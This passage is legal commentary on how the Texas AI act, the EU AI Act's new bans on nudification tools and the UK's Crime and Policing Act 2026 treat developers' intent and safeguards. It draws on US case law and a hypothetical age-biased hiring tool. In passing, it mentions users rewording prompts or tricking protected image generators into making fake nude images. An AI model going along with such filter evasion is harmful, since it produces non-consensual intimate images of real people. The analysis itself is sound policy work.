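- the system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

An authority can often prove the intended purpose from the company's own instructions and advertising, as when a website advertises undressing classmates. A system with several purposes can still fail the test on safeguards, so a company would gain little by arguing that "the intended purpose" means the only purpose. That reading would recreate the Texas problem of "sole intent".

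In recital 12, part of the regulation's preamble, the EU also expects a tool for making intimate images to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person shown. If an operator says that its undressing tool is for adults who upload pictures of themselves, a sentence in the terms of use is unlikely to be enough. Texas, by contrast, would have to prove that the operator's story was a sham.

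The test on safeguards does not depend on anyone's intent. "Reproducible" presumably means that an authority must be able to obtain such material again, so a single image is not enough. The phrase about technical modification limits what a developer is responsible for. Rewording a prompt to get past a filter is surely not a significant technical modification, but fine-tuning a model on thousands of sexual images probably is. Someone who did that and offered the result to others would probably be the developer of a new system with a prohibited intended purpose.

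A deployer breaches the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A designer who uses an unsafe image generator to draw landscapes does not breach them, even if the generator should never have been on sale, and neither does someone who generates the forbidden material by accident. Someone who tricks a well-protected system into making a fake nude image of a colleague does breach them.

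Private individuals are a harder case, because the AI Act exempts deployers from its obligations when their use is purely personal and non-professional. The European Commission considers criminal activity never purely personal. Whether the ban applies to a teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image may therefore depend on whether national criminal law forbids making the image.

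### What counts as an adequate safeguard?

Recital 12 lists measures developers could take, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and handling reports from the public. The measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. Developers must also be able to correct misuse that they observe or others report, so a good filter is not enough if a company ignores complaints.

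What is reasonable also depends on how the developer releases the system. A company that runs its generator through its own website can follow up cases of misuse, but one that publishes its model's weights cannot recall the copies, and recital 12 allows corrective measures to reflect that. Measures built into the model, such as refusal training, probably count for more with open models, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without a separate filter.

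The European Commission announced draft guidelines on the two bans in a press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The Commission also said it had asked Google, Apple and Meta, under a separate law on online platforms, what they do to keep nudification apps off their services.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the bans. Individuals can complain to them or go to court directly, whereas under the Texas act only the attorney general can sue. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for most companies, but Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower one applies to small and medium-sized enterprises. A company with a turnover of €2 million that runs an undressing app could therefore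 be fined at most €140,000. This seems low for the companies most likely to have the forbidden purpose, although the ban also requires them to leave the EU market.

### Were the new bans rushed, and are they too vague?

Some of the strongest criticism of the new bans came from groups that share their aim. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, complained that legislators had "rushed" the bans and used the wrong process. Article 112 of the AI Act already provided for regular review of the list of banned practices. AlgorithmWatch, one of the eight, calls the harms "real and severe" in its own *The AI Omnibus* but objects that legislators put the bans into a bill presented as technical simplification.

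The dates support the complaint about speed. One national government backed the ban's aim but was still waiting for the Council's lawyers to advise on including it, according to comments the Council of the EU (2026) collected in late February. Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on the whole bill on 13 March and the European Parliament followed about two weeks later. They agreed on a final text on 7 May, and the regulation is dated 8 July.

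In recitals 10 and 11, the legislature noted that Article 5 is subject to review under Article 112, and argued that the widespread use of "nudification" apps since 2024 had created an urgent need for an explicit ban. It also argued that the bans would make developers' obligations clearer, which is presumably how they fit into a bill about simplification. Euronews (2026) reports that no single EU law had specifically prohibited these practices, which fell under a mixture of rules on privacy, data protection, image rights and platforms. The legislature explained the urgency well, but not why it could not have carried out the review first.

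Legislators acted quickly but still narrowed the ban on intimate images. In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the proposed ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, but warned that it must not cover legitimate uses. The final text covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. It also excludes edits that do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown, such as replacing the background of an existing nude photograph.

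Another objection to the phrase "reasonable and adequate" is that a developer cannot tell in advance whether its safeguards will pass. The regulation makes this worse by using two standards. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden material, while recital 12 accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users of a popular generator make a million attempts, a filter that stops 99% of them greatly reduces the likelihood of such images but still lets 10,000 through. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the developer cannot safely rely on the recital's milder wording.

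The legislature presented the same phrase as a protection for developers. In recital 14, it cited the limit to "reasonable and adequate" measures as one reason the bans are a proportionate restriction on free expression and business. This is fair up to a point, because a fixed list of required filters would soon be out of date and might demand things the publisher of an open model cannot do. The timing is harder to defend. The Commission published its draft guidelines on the day the bans took effect, so developers will have to comply without final guidance for at least the first five weeks.

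The EU's test on safeguards moves much of the uncertainty to developers, whereas the Texas act leaves most of it with the attorney general. Under the EU test, the authority can test the system and examine its safeguards without establishing anyone's intent, but the developer has to guess how much protection is enough.

### The British offences

The United Kingdom has criminalised similar conduct. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds two offences to the law of England and Wales, and both apply to a "thing", which includes a program, electronic information or a service.

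Section 72 makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section was not yet in force in late July 2026.

The section does not specify how a court should decide what a thing was made for. The words "for use" suggest that the answer depends on the purpose of whoever made or adapted it, so the ability to produce abuse images is probably not enough. On that reading, the section would cover a copy of a general image model that someone had fine-tuned on abuse images, but not the general model itself.

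People who possess or supply such a thing have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. A supplier who ignored obvious signs would therefore be guilty. The maker does not have this defence, presumably because someone who makes a thing for a purpose knows the purpose.

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images", which look like intimate photographs or films of a person. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant was making, adapting or supplying the thing for that use. The maximum sentence is three years.

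This test still concerns purpose, but the prosecution must prove the purpose that an outsider would infer, not the defendant's private one. The operator of an undressing website cannot avoid liability by claiming that it was meant for photographers or medical students if the site's name, advertisements and prices suggest otherwise. The prosecution can use an internal email as part of the circumstances, but does not need one.

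Consent is relevant only to a defence, for which the defendant has to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent. This looks stricter than the EU's "reasonable and adequate" standard, because a defendant who omitted one reasonable measure has not taken all of them. The EU regulation also makes missing safeguards part of the breach, so the authority presumably has to prove that they are missing.

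The British test may be more lenient than the EU's toward general-purpose image generators. If a generator mostly draws landscapes and logos, a reasonable person would probably not think the company was supplying it for use as a generator of nude images, even if it had no filter. The answer might change if the company advertised a mode for sexual content, or kept the product unchanged after thousands of complaints. Under the EU's test, the missing filter alone could be enough.

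Directors and managers can be personally guilty under both British sections if a company commits the offence with their "consent or connivance". To convict one of them, the prosecution must prove what that person knew and accepted.

### The Texas, EU and UK tests compared

| Law | Whose state of mind counts | Whether effects suffice | What evidence decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas: discrimination | The developer's or deployer's intent | No, a disparate impact is not enough by itself | Instructions, messages and design choices, supported by test results |
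| Texas: sexual deepfakes | The developer's or distributor's "sole intent" | No | Signs that the system had no other goal |
| EU: manipulation and exploitation | Nobody's, though foreseeability matters | Yes, with a causal link to actual or likely significant harm | The system's behaviour, its effect on users and the precautions taken |
| EU: inferring emotions at work | Nobody's, unless the reason is medical or concerns safety | No harm is needed | What the system does and where the employer uses it |
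| EU: sexual images, intended purpose | The developer's, as its documents show it | Not needed | Instructions, advertising and technical documentation |
| EU: sexual images, missing safeguards | Nobody's | A foreseeable, reproducible outcome suffices if safeguards are inadequate | Repeated tests, the state of the art and the handling of reports |
| EU: sexual images, use | The deployer's purpose | No, accidents do not count | Prompts and attempts to get round safeguards |
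| UK section 72: child abuse images (not in force in late July 2026) | Probably the maker's purpose; suppliers can prove they had no knowledge or cause to suspect | No | How someone made or adapted the thing, and what warning signs a supplier saw |
| UK section 99: intimate images (in force) | The purpose a reasonable person would infer | No | All the circumstances, and whether the defendant took all reasonable steps |

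## How do courts infer what a company meant?

Companies seldom write down an unlawful aim, so proving one usually means inferring it from circumstances, such as what the company advertised or how it reacted to a warning. Under the new British offence on intimate images, a court can rely on what a reasonable person would conclude from those circumstances. An American court applying a law that requires intent must find that the company actually had the aim, though it uses much the same evidence.

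American judges developed their methods for inferring a company's intent mainly in cases about discrimination and about products that customers misuse. None of the cases below arose under an AI statute, so they would not bind a Texas court hearing a case under the state's AI act, though the court could borrow from them.

### Acting "because of" an effect

The usual definition of a discriminatory purpose comes from the US Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above nearly everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney, a state employee, got the second-highest mark on an exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Feeney argued that the preference unconstitutionally discriminated against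 women.

Her best argument was that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and the legislature knew that most veterans were men. The Court agreed that the legislature knew but held that knowledge was not enough. A decision-maker has a discriminatory purpose only if it "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least in part "because of," and not merely "in spite of," the harm to a group. Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans, and it accepted the effect on women.

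In *Feeney*, the Court refused to apply the looser civil approach to intent, even though it was a civil case. A court interpreting the Texas act would have good reason to do the same. If it did, showing that a developer knew its hiring tool rejected older people would not be enough to prove intent.

Two phrases in the definition make it less favorable to defendants. "At least in part" means that a company can have a discriminatory purpose even if it also has other aims. "Reaffirmed" means that a decision to keep a system counts as well as the decision to build it. A company that trained a tool innocently can therefore acquire a discriminatory purpose later, if it discovers that the tool disadvantages a group and keeps it for that reason.

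The effect is also evidence of intent. The Supreme Court accepted in *Feeney* that when harm to a group is inevitable, a judge can draw "a strong inference" that the decision-maker wanted it. The inference failed in that case because the law had a convincing neutral explanation and also disadvantaged many men. With the hiring tool, a court would look at how many younger people the same factor excludes. A rule against anyone who graduated before 1993 would support the inference more strongly than a requirement for a recent software certificate, because the certificate requirement also excludes many 30-year-olds and the graduation rule excludes none.

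*Intent & Equal Protection* (1983), a law review article, went too far in arguing that *Feeney* had made the intent standard "virtually useless" as a test of race and gender discrimination, since courts still accept circumstantial evidence. But its criticism is fair when decision-makers have a respectable reason for a choice and do not care whom it harms. Software companies nearly always have a respectable reason, such as speed or accuracy.

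### The Arlington Heights factors

The standard list of circumstantial evidence comes from the Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977). A nonprofit developer wanted to build racially integrated housing for people on low and moderate incomes, and an Illinois village refused to rezone the land. The developer lost because it had not proved that race motivated the refusal. The factors are as follows, each with an invented example from the hiring tool:

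- **The effect of the decision on one group.** The tool rejects nearly everyone over 55.
- **The historical background, especially earlier discriminatory decisions.** The company once sold a filter for finding "digital natives".
- **The sequence of events before the decision.** The company added graduation year to the model a week after a client complained that its shortlists were too old.
- **Departures from normal procedure.** Every other product went through a bias review, and this one skipped it.
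- **Departures from the usual criteria.** The company normally removes any input that does not improve accuracy, but it kept graduation year, which made no difference.
- **The official record, including what decision-makers said at the time.** For a company, this means design documents, meeting notes and chat messages.

The list is not exhaustive, and a plaintiff does not need every item on it. The Court wrote it with public bodies in mind, but it suits large companies fairly well because they also have procedures to depart from. It is less useful against a four-person start-up that has never had procedures such as a bias review.

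### Showing that the stated reason is false

Employment lawyers have a more structured method, from the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). It has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that they belong to a protected group, that they applied and were qualified, that the employer rejected them, and that it went on looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the rejection. It needs some evidence for the reason but does not have to prove that the reason was the real one.
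3. The applicant shows that the reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination.

The applicant has the burden of proving intent throughout the case. If the court disbelieves the reason the employer gave for its decision, it may infer discrimination but does not have to, because an employer might also lie to hide something merely embarrassing.

Hiring software complicates the second step. The Supreme Court has required the employer's reason to be clear and reasonably specific, and "the model gave her a low score" describes what happened without explaining it. An employer that cannot find out why its tool gave someone a low score may therefore struggle to give an adequate reason. If the employer does give one, the applicant can check it against the tool's behaviour. For example, the employer might say that graduation year is a measure of up-to-date skills. That explanation looks doubtful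 if a course that a 58-year-old finished last spring doesn't affect the tool's score.

Employers often have mixed motives. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), which appears in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, the Supreme Court held that once an employee shows that an unlawful motive played a part, the employer must prove that it would have made the same decision without it. Congress later made the rule tougher on employers for characteristics such as race and sex. For age, however, the Court held in 2009 that the worker must prove that the employer would have decided differently if not for age. Under federal law, a woman rejected partly because of her sex can therefore win on evidence that would not be enough for a 58-year-old rejected partly because of age. Under Texas employment law, an older worker need only prove that age was a motivating factor. The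 state's AI act covers discrimination that either state or federal law forbids, so the attorney general would probably rely on the state rule.

### When customers misuse a product

*MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005) shows how a court can find an unlawful aim behind a product with lawful uses. Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away software that let people copy any kind of file from one another's computers. A statistician for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. The US Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement.

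Most of the evidence of that object came from the companies' own documents. Both companies had pursued former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that copyright holders had sued. One StreamCast executive wrote of capturing "the flood of their 32 million users" if a court shut Napster down. When users emailed asking how to play copyrighted films they had downloaded, the companies helped them. Both companies sold advertising, so they earned more as people copied more. Neither tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network.

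The Court gave less weight to the advertising revenue and the lack of a filter, neither of which would have been enough without the other evidence. It also said in *Grokster* that a company is not liable merely because it knows of infringement or offers ordinary technical support. An AI developer that advertises its image generator as the replacement for a banned undressing app is in much the same position as StreamCast, but a developer that has simply never built a filter is not.

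Plaintiffs have done worse in more recent cases. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting Islamic State recruit and raise money on their platforms. The statute covered anyone who aids terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance", but the Supreme Court required conscious and culpable participation in the attack. The companies had treated Islamic State much like any other user. Their recommendation algorithms matched any content with anyone likely to view it, so recommending the group's videos did not count as active help.

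Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* disputes that these algorithms are passive. The objection is stronger for a chatbot. A recommendation algorithm passes on what someone else wrote, but a chatbot composes its own answers, and its developer has trained it to give some kinds of answer and avoid others. The developer would therefore find it harder to claim that it only stood by, although the plaintiff would still have to show that the developer wanted the harmful answers. Courts may also be able to distinguish the case, because Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson described the ruling as "narrow in important respects" in a separate opinion, which the law firm Akerman reproduces.

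In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused seven American gun manufacturers of helping dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. It pointed to the companies' designs, including a pistol called "El Jefe" and another with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that law-abiding customers might like the same pistols and that knowing some unidentified dealers break the law amounts to indifference rather than assistance. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that offers an "uncensored" mode can point out that novelists want it too.

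The Court contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy that it had held criminally responsible in 1943 for helping a small-town doctor supply morphine illegally. The pharmacy sold him at least 300 times as much morphine as a typical doctor needed. It also gave him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and carried on after the authorities warned it. An AI company would look more like the pharmacy if it offered a discount to a customer whose requests were almost all for nude images of real people.

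Mexico also lost before discovery, when the parties to a lawsuit exchange internal documents, while the copyright holders in *Grokster* had internal emails. How much a plaintiff can prove about intent may depend on whether the case reaches discovery.

### What Cox v. Sony changed

The Supreme Court narrowed the copyright rules further in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Over roughly two years, Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that people were using its connections to copy music illegally. It cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. According to the music companies, staff had said they did not want to act on the notices because Cox would lose revenue. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

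All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven held that a copyright owner can show the necessary intent only by proving that the company actively encouraged infringement or sold a service "tailored" to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox's knowledge of infringement was not enough, and its warnings and suspensions counted in its favour.

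The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that the decision makes it harder to win copyright cases against technology companies whose tools other people misuse, and gives generative AI as an example. The decision's influence outside copyright is uncertain, but the two routes resemble parts of the Texas act. Actively encouraging users is close to the act's ban on systems intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm or crime, and a "tailored" service is close to one built with the "sole intent" of producing sexual deepfakes.

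Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority's limit was artificial. She argued that a court can sometimes infer intent from near-certain knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person can be said to intend the shooting, even without wanting it. Cox was still not liable under this approach because the notices identified only a connection, so Cox could not tell which member of a household was copying music.

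An AI developer often knows much more, because its logs may include the user's account, the text of the request and the image its system produced. If the developer reads those logs and continues to serve a user who keeps making nude images of the same colleague, Sotomayor's reasoning would support a finding of intent. The majority's reasoning would support that finding only if the developer had encouraged the user or built a tool with little other use.

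All these defendants faced claims that they had helped someone else do wrong. The Texas act instead forbids the developer's own conduct. The state would not have to identify a user who broke the law, but it would still have to prove the developer's aim. A court would probably look to these cases when deciding how the state could prove it.

### How a company comes to have an intention

Courts normally attribute to a company the state of mind of an employee who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this principle for criminal law in 1909. If one programmer wrote the age rule in version A of the hiring tool to please clients, a court would usually attribute that programmer's intent to the company, even if the directors never knew about the rule.

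Discrimination law can go further when a biased employee influences someone else's decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), two supervisors who resented a technician's military service made complaints that led to his dismissal, although the manager who dismissed him did not share their hostility. The Supreme Court held that the employer can still be liable if the biased supervisor meant to bring about the dismissal and helped to cause it. The manager's position is similar to that of a recruiter who innocently follows scores from a rule that a biased colleague wrote. The argument for liability is weaker if the employer bought the scoring tool, because the person who wrote the rule then works for a different company.

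Pooling what several employees knew is more controversial. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different bank employees knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals, which the bank had failed to report. The case for pooling is that a company could otherwise stay ignorant by keeping its departments apart. But in a 2004 securities fraud case, the federal appeals court that covers Texas declined to pool and looked instead at the state of mind of the individuals responsible for the misleading statements.

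Even if a court pools employees' knowledge, the state may still lose in version B. Suppose the tester knows that the tool rejects older people, the sales staff know that clients like young shortlists, and the manager who approves the launch knows neither fact. The court would then treat the company as knowing both facts, but no one kept the pattern in order to please clients. Under *Feeney*, the state would need to find a person who knew about the pattern, wanted its effect and had some say in keeping it.

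### European equality law

European courts can often decide discrimination cases without inferring intent. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, explain that direct discrimination in British law depends on whether a protected characteristic was the reason for worse treatment. Intent is irrelevant, and the claimant need not show hostility. They criticise computer scientists for relying on American law and assuming that a developer can avoid direct discrimination by deleting the protected characteristic from the data. In British and EU law, using a proxy that corresponds exactly to the characteristic is also direct discrimination.

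In a leading British case, a council let people of state pension age swim free, when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay, but his wife, also 61, did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but in 1990 the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated against him. Massachusetts won *Feeney* because of its good motives, whereas the council lost despite having them. The comparison is imperfect because pension age corresponded exactly to sex, while veteran status did not.

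If the hiring tool takes age as an input and marks older people down for it, that is direct discrimination in all three versions, including version C, where nobody noticed. If the tool relies on graduation year, which does not match age exactly because some people graduate at 45, that would more likely be indirect discrimination, which means applying a neutral practice that puts one group at a disadvantage. An employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. British law also allows that defence for direct discrimination by age, though not by race or sex. Either way, the court focuses on what the tool does and whether the employer can justify it.

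### Should American law stop looking for intent?

Ayres and Balkin want American law to rely on objective standards for AI as well, so that an employer cannot escape a law that depends on intent by replacing a prejudiced recruiter with a program. They suggest the law could presume that the people behind a program intend its reasonably foreseeable consequences. It could instead drop intent and require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was.

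Feeney argued for essentially this presumption and lost. A legislature could still adopt it by statute, but Texas lawmakers considered a duty of care and replaced it with an intent requirement, so a court could hardly restore that duty through interpretation.

If the law presumes that suppliers intend all foreseeable misuse, it also gives them a reason to refuse service to many people who have done nothing wrong. In *Cox*, the company could often have stopped a known infringer only by cutting off a connection that a whole household, dormitory or hospital shared. Ayres and Balkin can reply that a duty of reasonable care would take those people into account. That is true, but the presumption makes no allowance for them.

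If the age pattern in version C was foreseeable, the presumption would also label its careless developer's discrimination "intended", the same label given to the developer in version A who deliberately wrote the rule. A separate duty of care, with lower penalties than a ban on deliberate discrimination, would cover careless developers without labeling their conduct intentional.

### Why version B is the hard case

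Applied to the three versions, the tools give these results:

| Test | Version A: written rule | Version B: known pattern | Version C: unnoticed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because of" the effect | Met | Depends on why the company kept the pattern | Not met |
| Pretext | A neutral explanation would be false | The explanation may be true, false or only part of the truth | The company may have no explanation, but it is not hiding one |
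| Encouraging employers to discriminate | Likely, if the company sold the rule as a feature | Only if it promoted young shortlists | No |
| European direct discrimination | Yes, unless justified | Depends on the input the tool uses | Same as version B |

In version B, the company's excuse that a fix would have delayed the launch by a month is an "in spite of" explanation. If it is true, the company wins under *Feeney*. The state would try to show that it is false or incomplete. It might find that the company had delayed an earlier launch by six weeks to correct a fault that marked down graduates of one university, or that the company had boasted in a sales presentation about the average age of the people on its shortlists.

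A manager's reply to the tester could be decisive or useless as evidence, depending on its wording. "Clients won't mind" suggests indifference, which is not enough to show intent, while "Clients will love this" suggests that the manager saw excluding older people as an advantage. The company's excuse also gets weaker with time. A month's delay may explain why it launched with the pattern in place, but not why the pattern is still there a year later, after several other updates.

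## What records would show a developer's purpose, and who can demand them?

The case involving version B of the hiring tool may depend on one manager's reply to a tester. An investigator can use that reply only after learning that it exists and getting a copy.

### What the Texas attorney general can ask for

Under the Texas AI act, the attorney general investigates by issuing civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for information that the state can make before it sues. The attorney general can issue one only after a complaint arrives through the online portal. The Texas Legislature listed eight things that the attorney general may then request from the person or company named in the complaint:

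1. a high-level description of the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits;
2. a description of the type of data used to program or train it;
3. a high-level description of the categories of data it takes as inputs;
4. a high-level description of its outputs;
5. any metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance;
6. its known limitations;
7. a high-level description of the company's monitoring after release and its safeguards for users;
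8. any other relevant documentation "reasonably necessary" for the investigation.

Four of the eight are only "high-level" descriptions, which the company writes after learning it is under investigation. The developers in versions A, B and C would probably all describe their tools as software that helps recruiters find promising applicants faster.

Metrics and known limitations are more useful. If a company tracks the average age of the people it shortlists and counts a fall as an improvement, that metric is better evidence of its purpose than anything it writes under the first item. In version C the company has no known limitation to list, but in version B it has to decide whether to list the tester's finding, which would prove that it knew about the age pattern.

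The eighth item matters most because it is the one that clearly covers existing emails, source code and test reports. Internal messages are reasonably necessary to the investigation because most of the act's prohibitions depend on intent, which nobody can establish from high-level descriptions. A company could still argue that a catch-all at the end of a list covers only documents similar to the other items, which is a common way of reading statutes, but that argument seems weak here.

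The act borrows its procedure from the state's antitrust law. Under the Texas Legislature's *Civil Investigative Demands* (2023), the attorney general can require documents, sworn written answers and oral testimony. Someone with knowledge of the search must swear that the company has handed over everything requested. Anyone who hides, alters or destroys material, or gives inaccurate information, to evade a demand commits a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail and a $5,000 fine. So the company in version B would take a serious risk by leaving the tester's finding out of its answer.

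Testimony would be especially valuable in version B because an investigator could ask the manager why the pattern stayed. But the AI act's own list includes only descriptions, metrics, limitations and documentation, so a company might object that the act doesn't let the attorney general question anyone. The state could reply that the act adopts the antitrust procedure and doesn't exclude testimony.

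The attorney general may request the eight items from "the person reported", so a developer whom nobody has reported could refuse to answer. A rejected job applicant, for example, usually knows which employer turned them down but not which company made the software. The state could reasonably respond that the antitrust procedure lets the attorney general send a demand to anyone who may have relevant information. But that procedure bars demands for documents from a sole proprietor or partnership with a gross income of $5 million a year or less. Two people running an undressing website as a partnership could therefore be exempt from producing documents, though they might still have to answer written questions.

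### How much suspicion is enough?

On 13 March 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas made investigative demands harder to resist with its ruling in *Office of the Attorney General v. PFLAG, Inc*. Bloomberg Law's *Child Trans Care Documents Must Be Released, Texas Court Says* (2026) reports that the ruling was unanimous.

PFLAG, a nonprofit that supports LGBTQ+ people and their families, joined a lawsuit against Texas's ban on gender-transition treatment for minors. Its director said in an affidavit that families were asking about "alternative avenues to maintain care in Texas". The attorney general's office suspected that some doctors were giving banned treatments and billing insurers for something else, and it demanded the documents behind the affidavit. PFLAG replied that the phrase referred only to lawful care. The trial court agreed with PFLAG without looking at the documents.

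The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision. The attorney general does not have to prove that the recipient of a demand has relevant documents, because "belief—not proof—will suffice", if a reasonable person could share that belief. A court should not block a demand just because the recipient has an innocent explanation or promises that its files are of no interest. The recipient can still withhold privileged documents, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, but must list them in a log. In *Texas Charts A Course on Investigative Authority*, Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2026) conclude that the court "raised the bar for early CID [civil investigative demand] challenges".

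By this reasoning, a software company could not defeat a demand for records by insisting its hiring tool is neutral. The recipient does not have to be a suspect either, since the investigation concerned doctors, not PFLAG. An employer that bought the tool might therefore have to hand over the sales emails it received, in which the developer may have described the tool more candidly than on its website.

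The ruling interprets the consumer protection law, not the antitrust procedure that the AI act uses, but the standards are close. Under the consumer law, the attorney general's office can demand records when it "believes" that someone may have relevant material. The antitrust procedure requires "reason to believe" it, and also requires courts to presume that the attorney general acted in good faith.

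More importantly, the consumer law, unlike the AI act, does not require a complaint. The attorney general could use it to investigate an AI company's advertising and come across evidence of a forbidden purpose. But the office may disclose what it obtains only when necessary to enforce the consumer law, so an email that proves intentional discrimination might be unusable in a lawsuit that relies only on the AI act.

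The state also took a long time to win. The attorney general sent the first demand in February 2024, and 25 months later the case went back to the trial court. A company can keep selling its product while it fights a demand.

### What European and federal authorities can demand

The EU requires some developers to create the relevant records in advance. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the tasks the model is meant to perform, its acceptable-use policy, how the developer obtained and selected the training data, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risks.

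The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code. Companies that breach these duties, supply misleading information or refuse access to the model can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers cover the large model behind a chatbot but not a small company's hiring tool. From December 2027, the high-risk rules will require similar documentation for the tool, including test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The company in version A will then have to either record its age rule and the reason for it or leave both out. If an inspector later finds the rule in the code, the omission will suggest that the company had something to hide.

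The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it was looking for possible consumer protection violations at the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays a claim from a person familiar with the investigation that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

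That selection suits a deception case, in which the FTC compares a company's promises with what happened and does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. But the incident files could also be good evidence of purpose, because they should show when a company learned of a problem and what it did next.

### Which records separate a purpose from an accident?

A record is good evidence of purpose if it would differ between versions A, B and C. It is better evidence if its author wrote it to get work done rather than to impress outsiders. The table ranks nine kinds of record from most to least useful for the hiring tool. The rows on system prompts and grading instructions assume that the tool scores applications with a language model.

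| Record | Version A: written rule | Version B: known pattern | Version C: unnoticed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal messages | A request for the age rule, with a reason | A discussion of the tester's warning | Nothing about age |
| 2. Test results and the response | A check that the rule works | The tester's report, and no fix | No test by age |
| 3. Change history | The rule, its author and its date | No rule, but perhaps a rejected request for a fix | No rule and no request |
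| 4. System prompts | "Score anyone who graduated before 1993 below 40" | Neutral | Neutral |
| 5. Grading instructions | "Mark down applicants near retirement" | "Reward agreement with past recruiters" | Same as version B |
| 6. Training-data selection | Perhaps someone removed successful older applicants | Ten years of old decisions, still in use after the warning | The same ten years of decisions |
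| 7. Stated purpose and marketing | Perhaps a hint, such as "build a younger team" | Perhaps the same hint | "Find better people faster" |
| 8. Published behaviour specification | "Treats every applicant fairly" | The same | The same |
| 9. Terms of use | Customers must obey discrimination law | The same | The same |

Internal messages are the first records to examine because people give their reasons in them, but they are easy to misread. A joke from a junior programmer proves little about the company, and a manager may have settled the important question by phone.

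Test results are much more informative alongside records of how the company responded to them. A report that the tool rejects older people proves that the company knew, but a regulator also wants to see who read the report, what they proposed and whether anyone tested the tool again after a fix. Along with internal messages, these are the only records in the table that reliably distinguish version B from version C.

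Programmers' software keeps a change history, which logs each change to the code, usually with a name, a date and a short explanation. This history is very useful for identifying version A, and it is difficult to alter afterwards because other employees often have copies. A system prompt can be just as revealing, but an auditor who sees only the current prompt will miss any instructions the company has deleted, so the two records are best read together.

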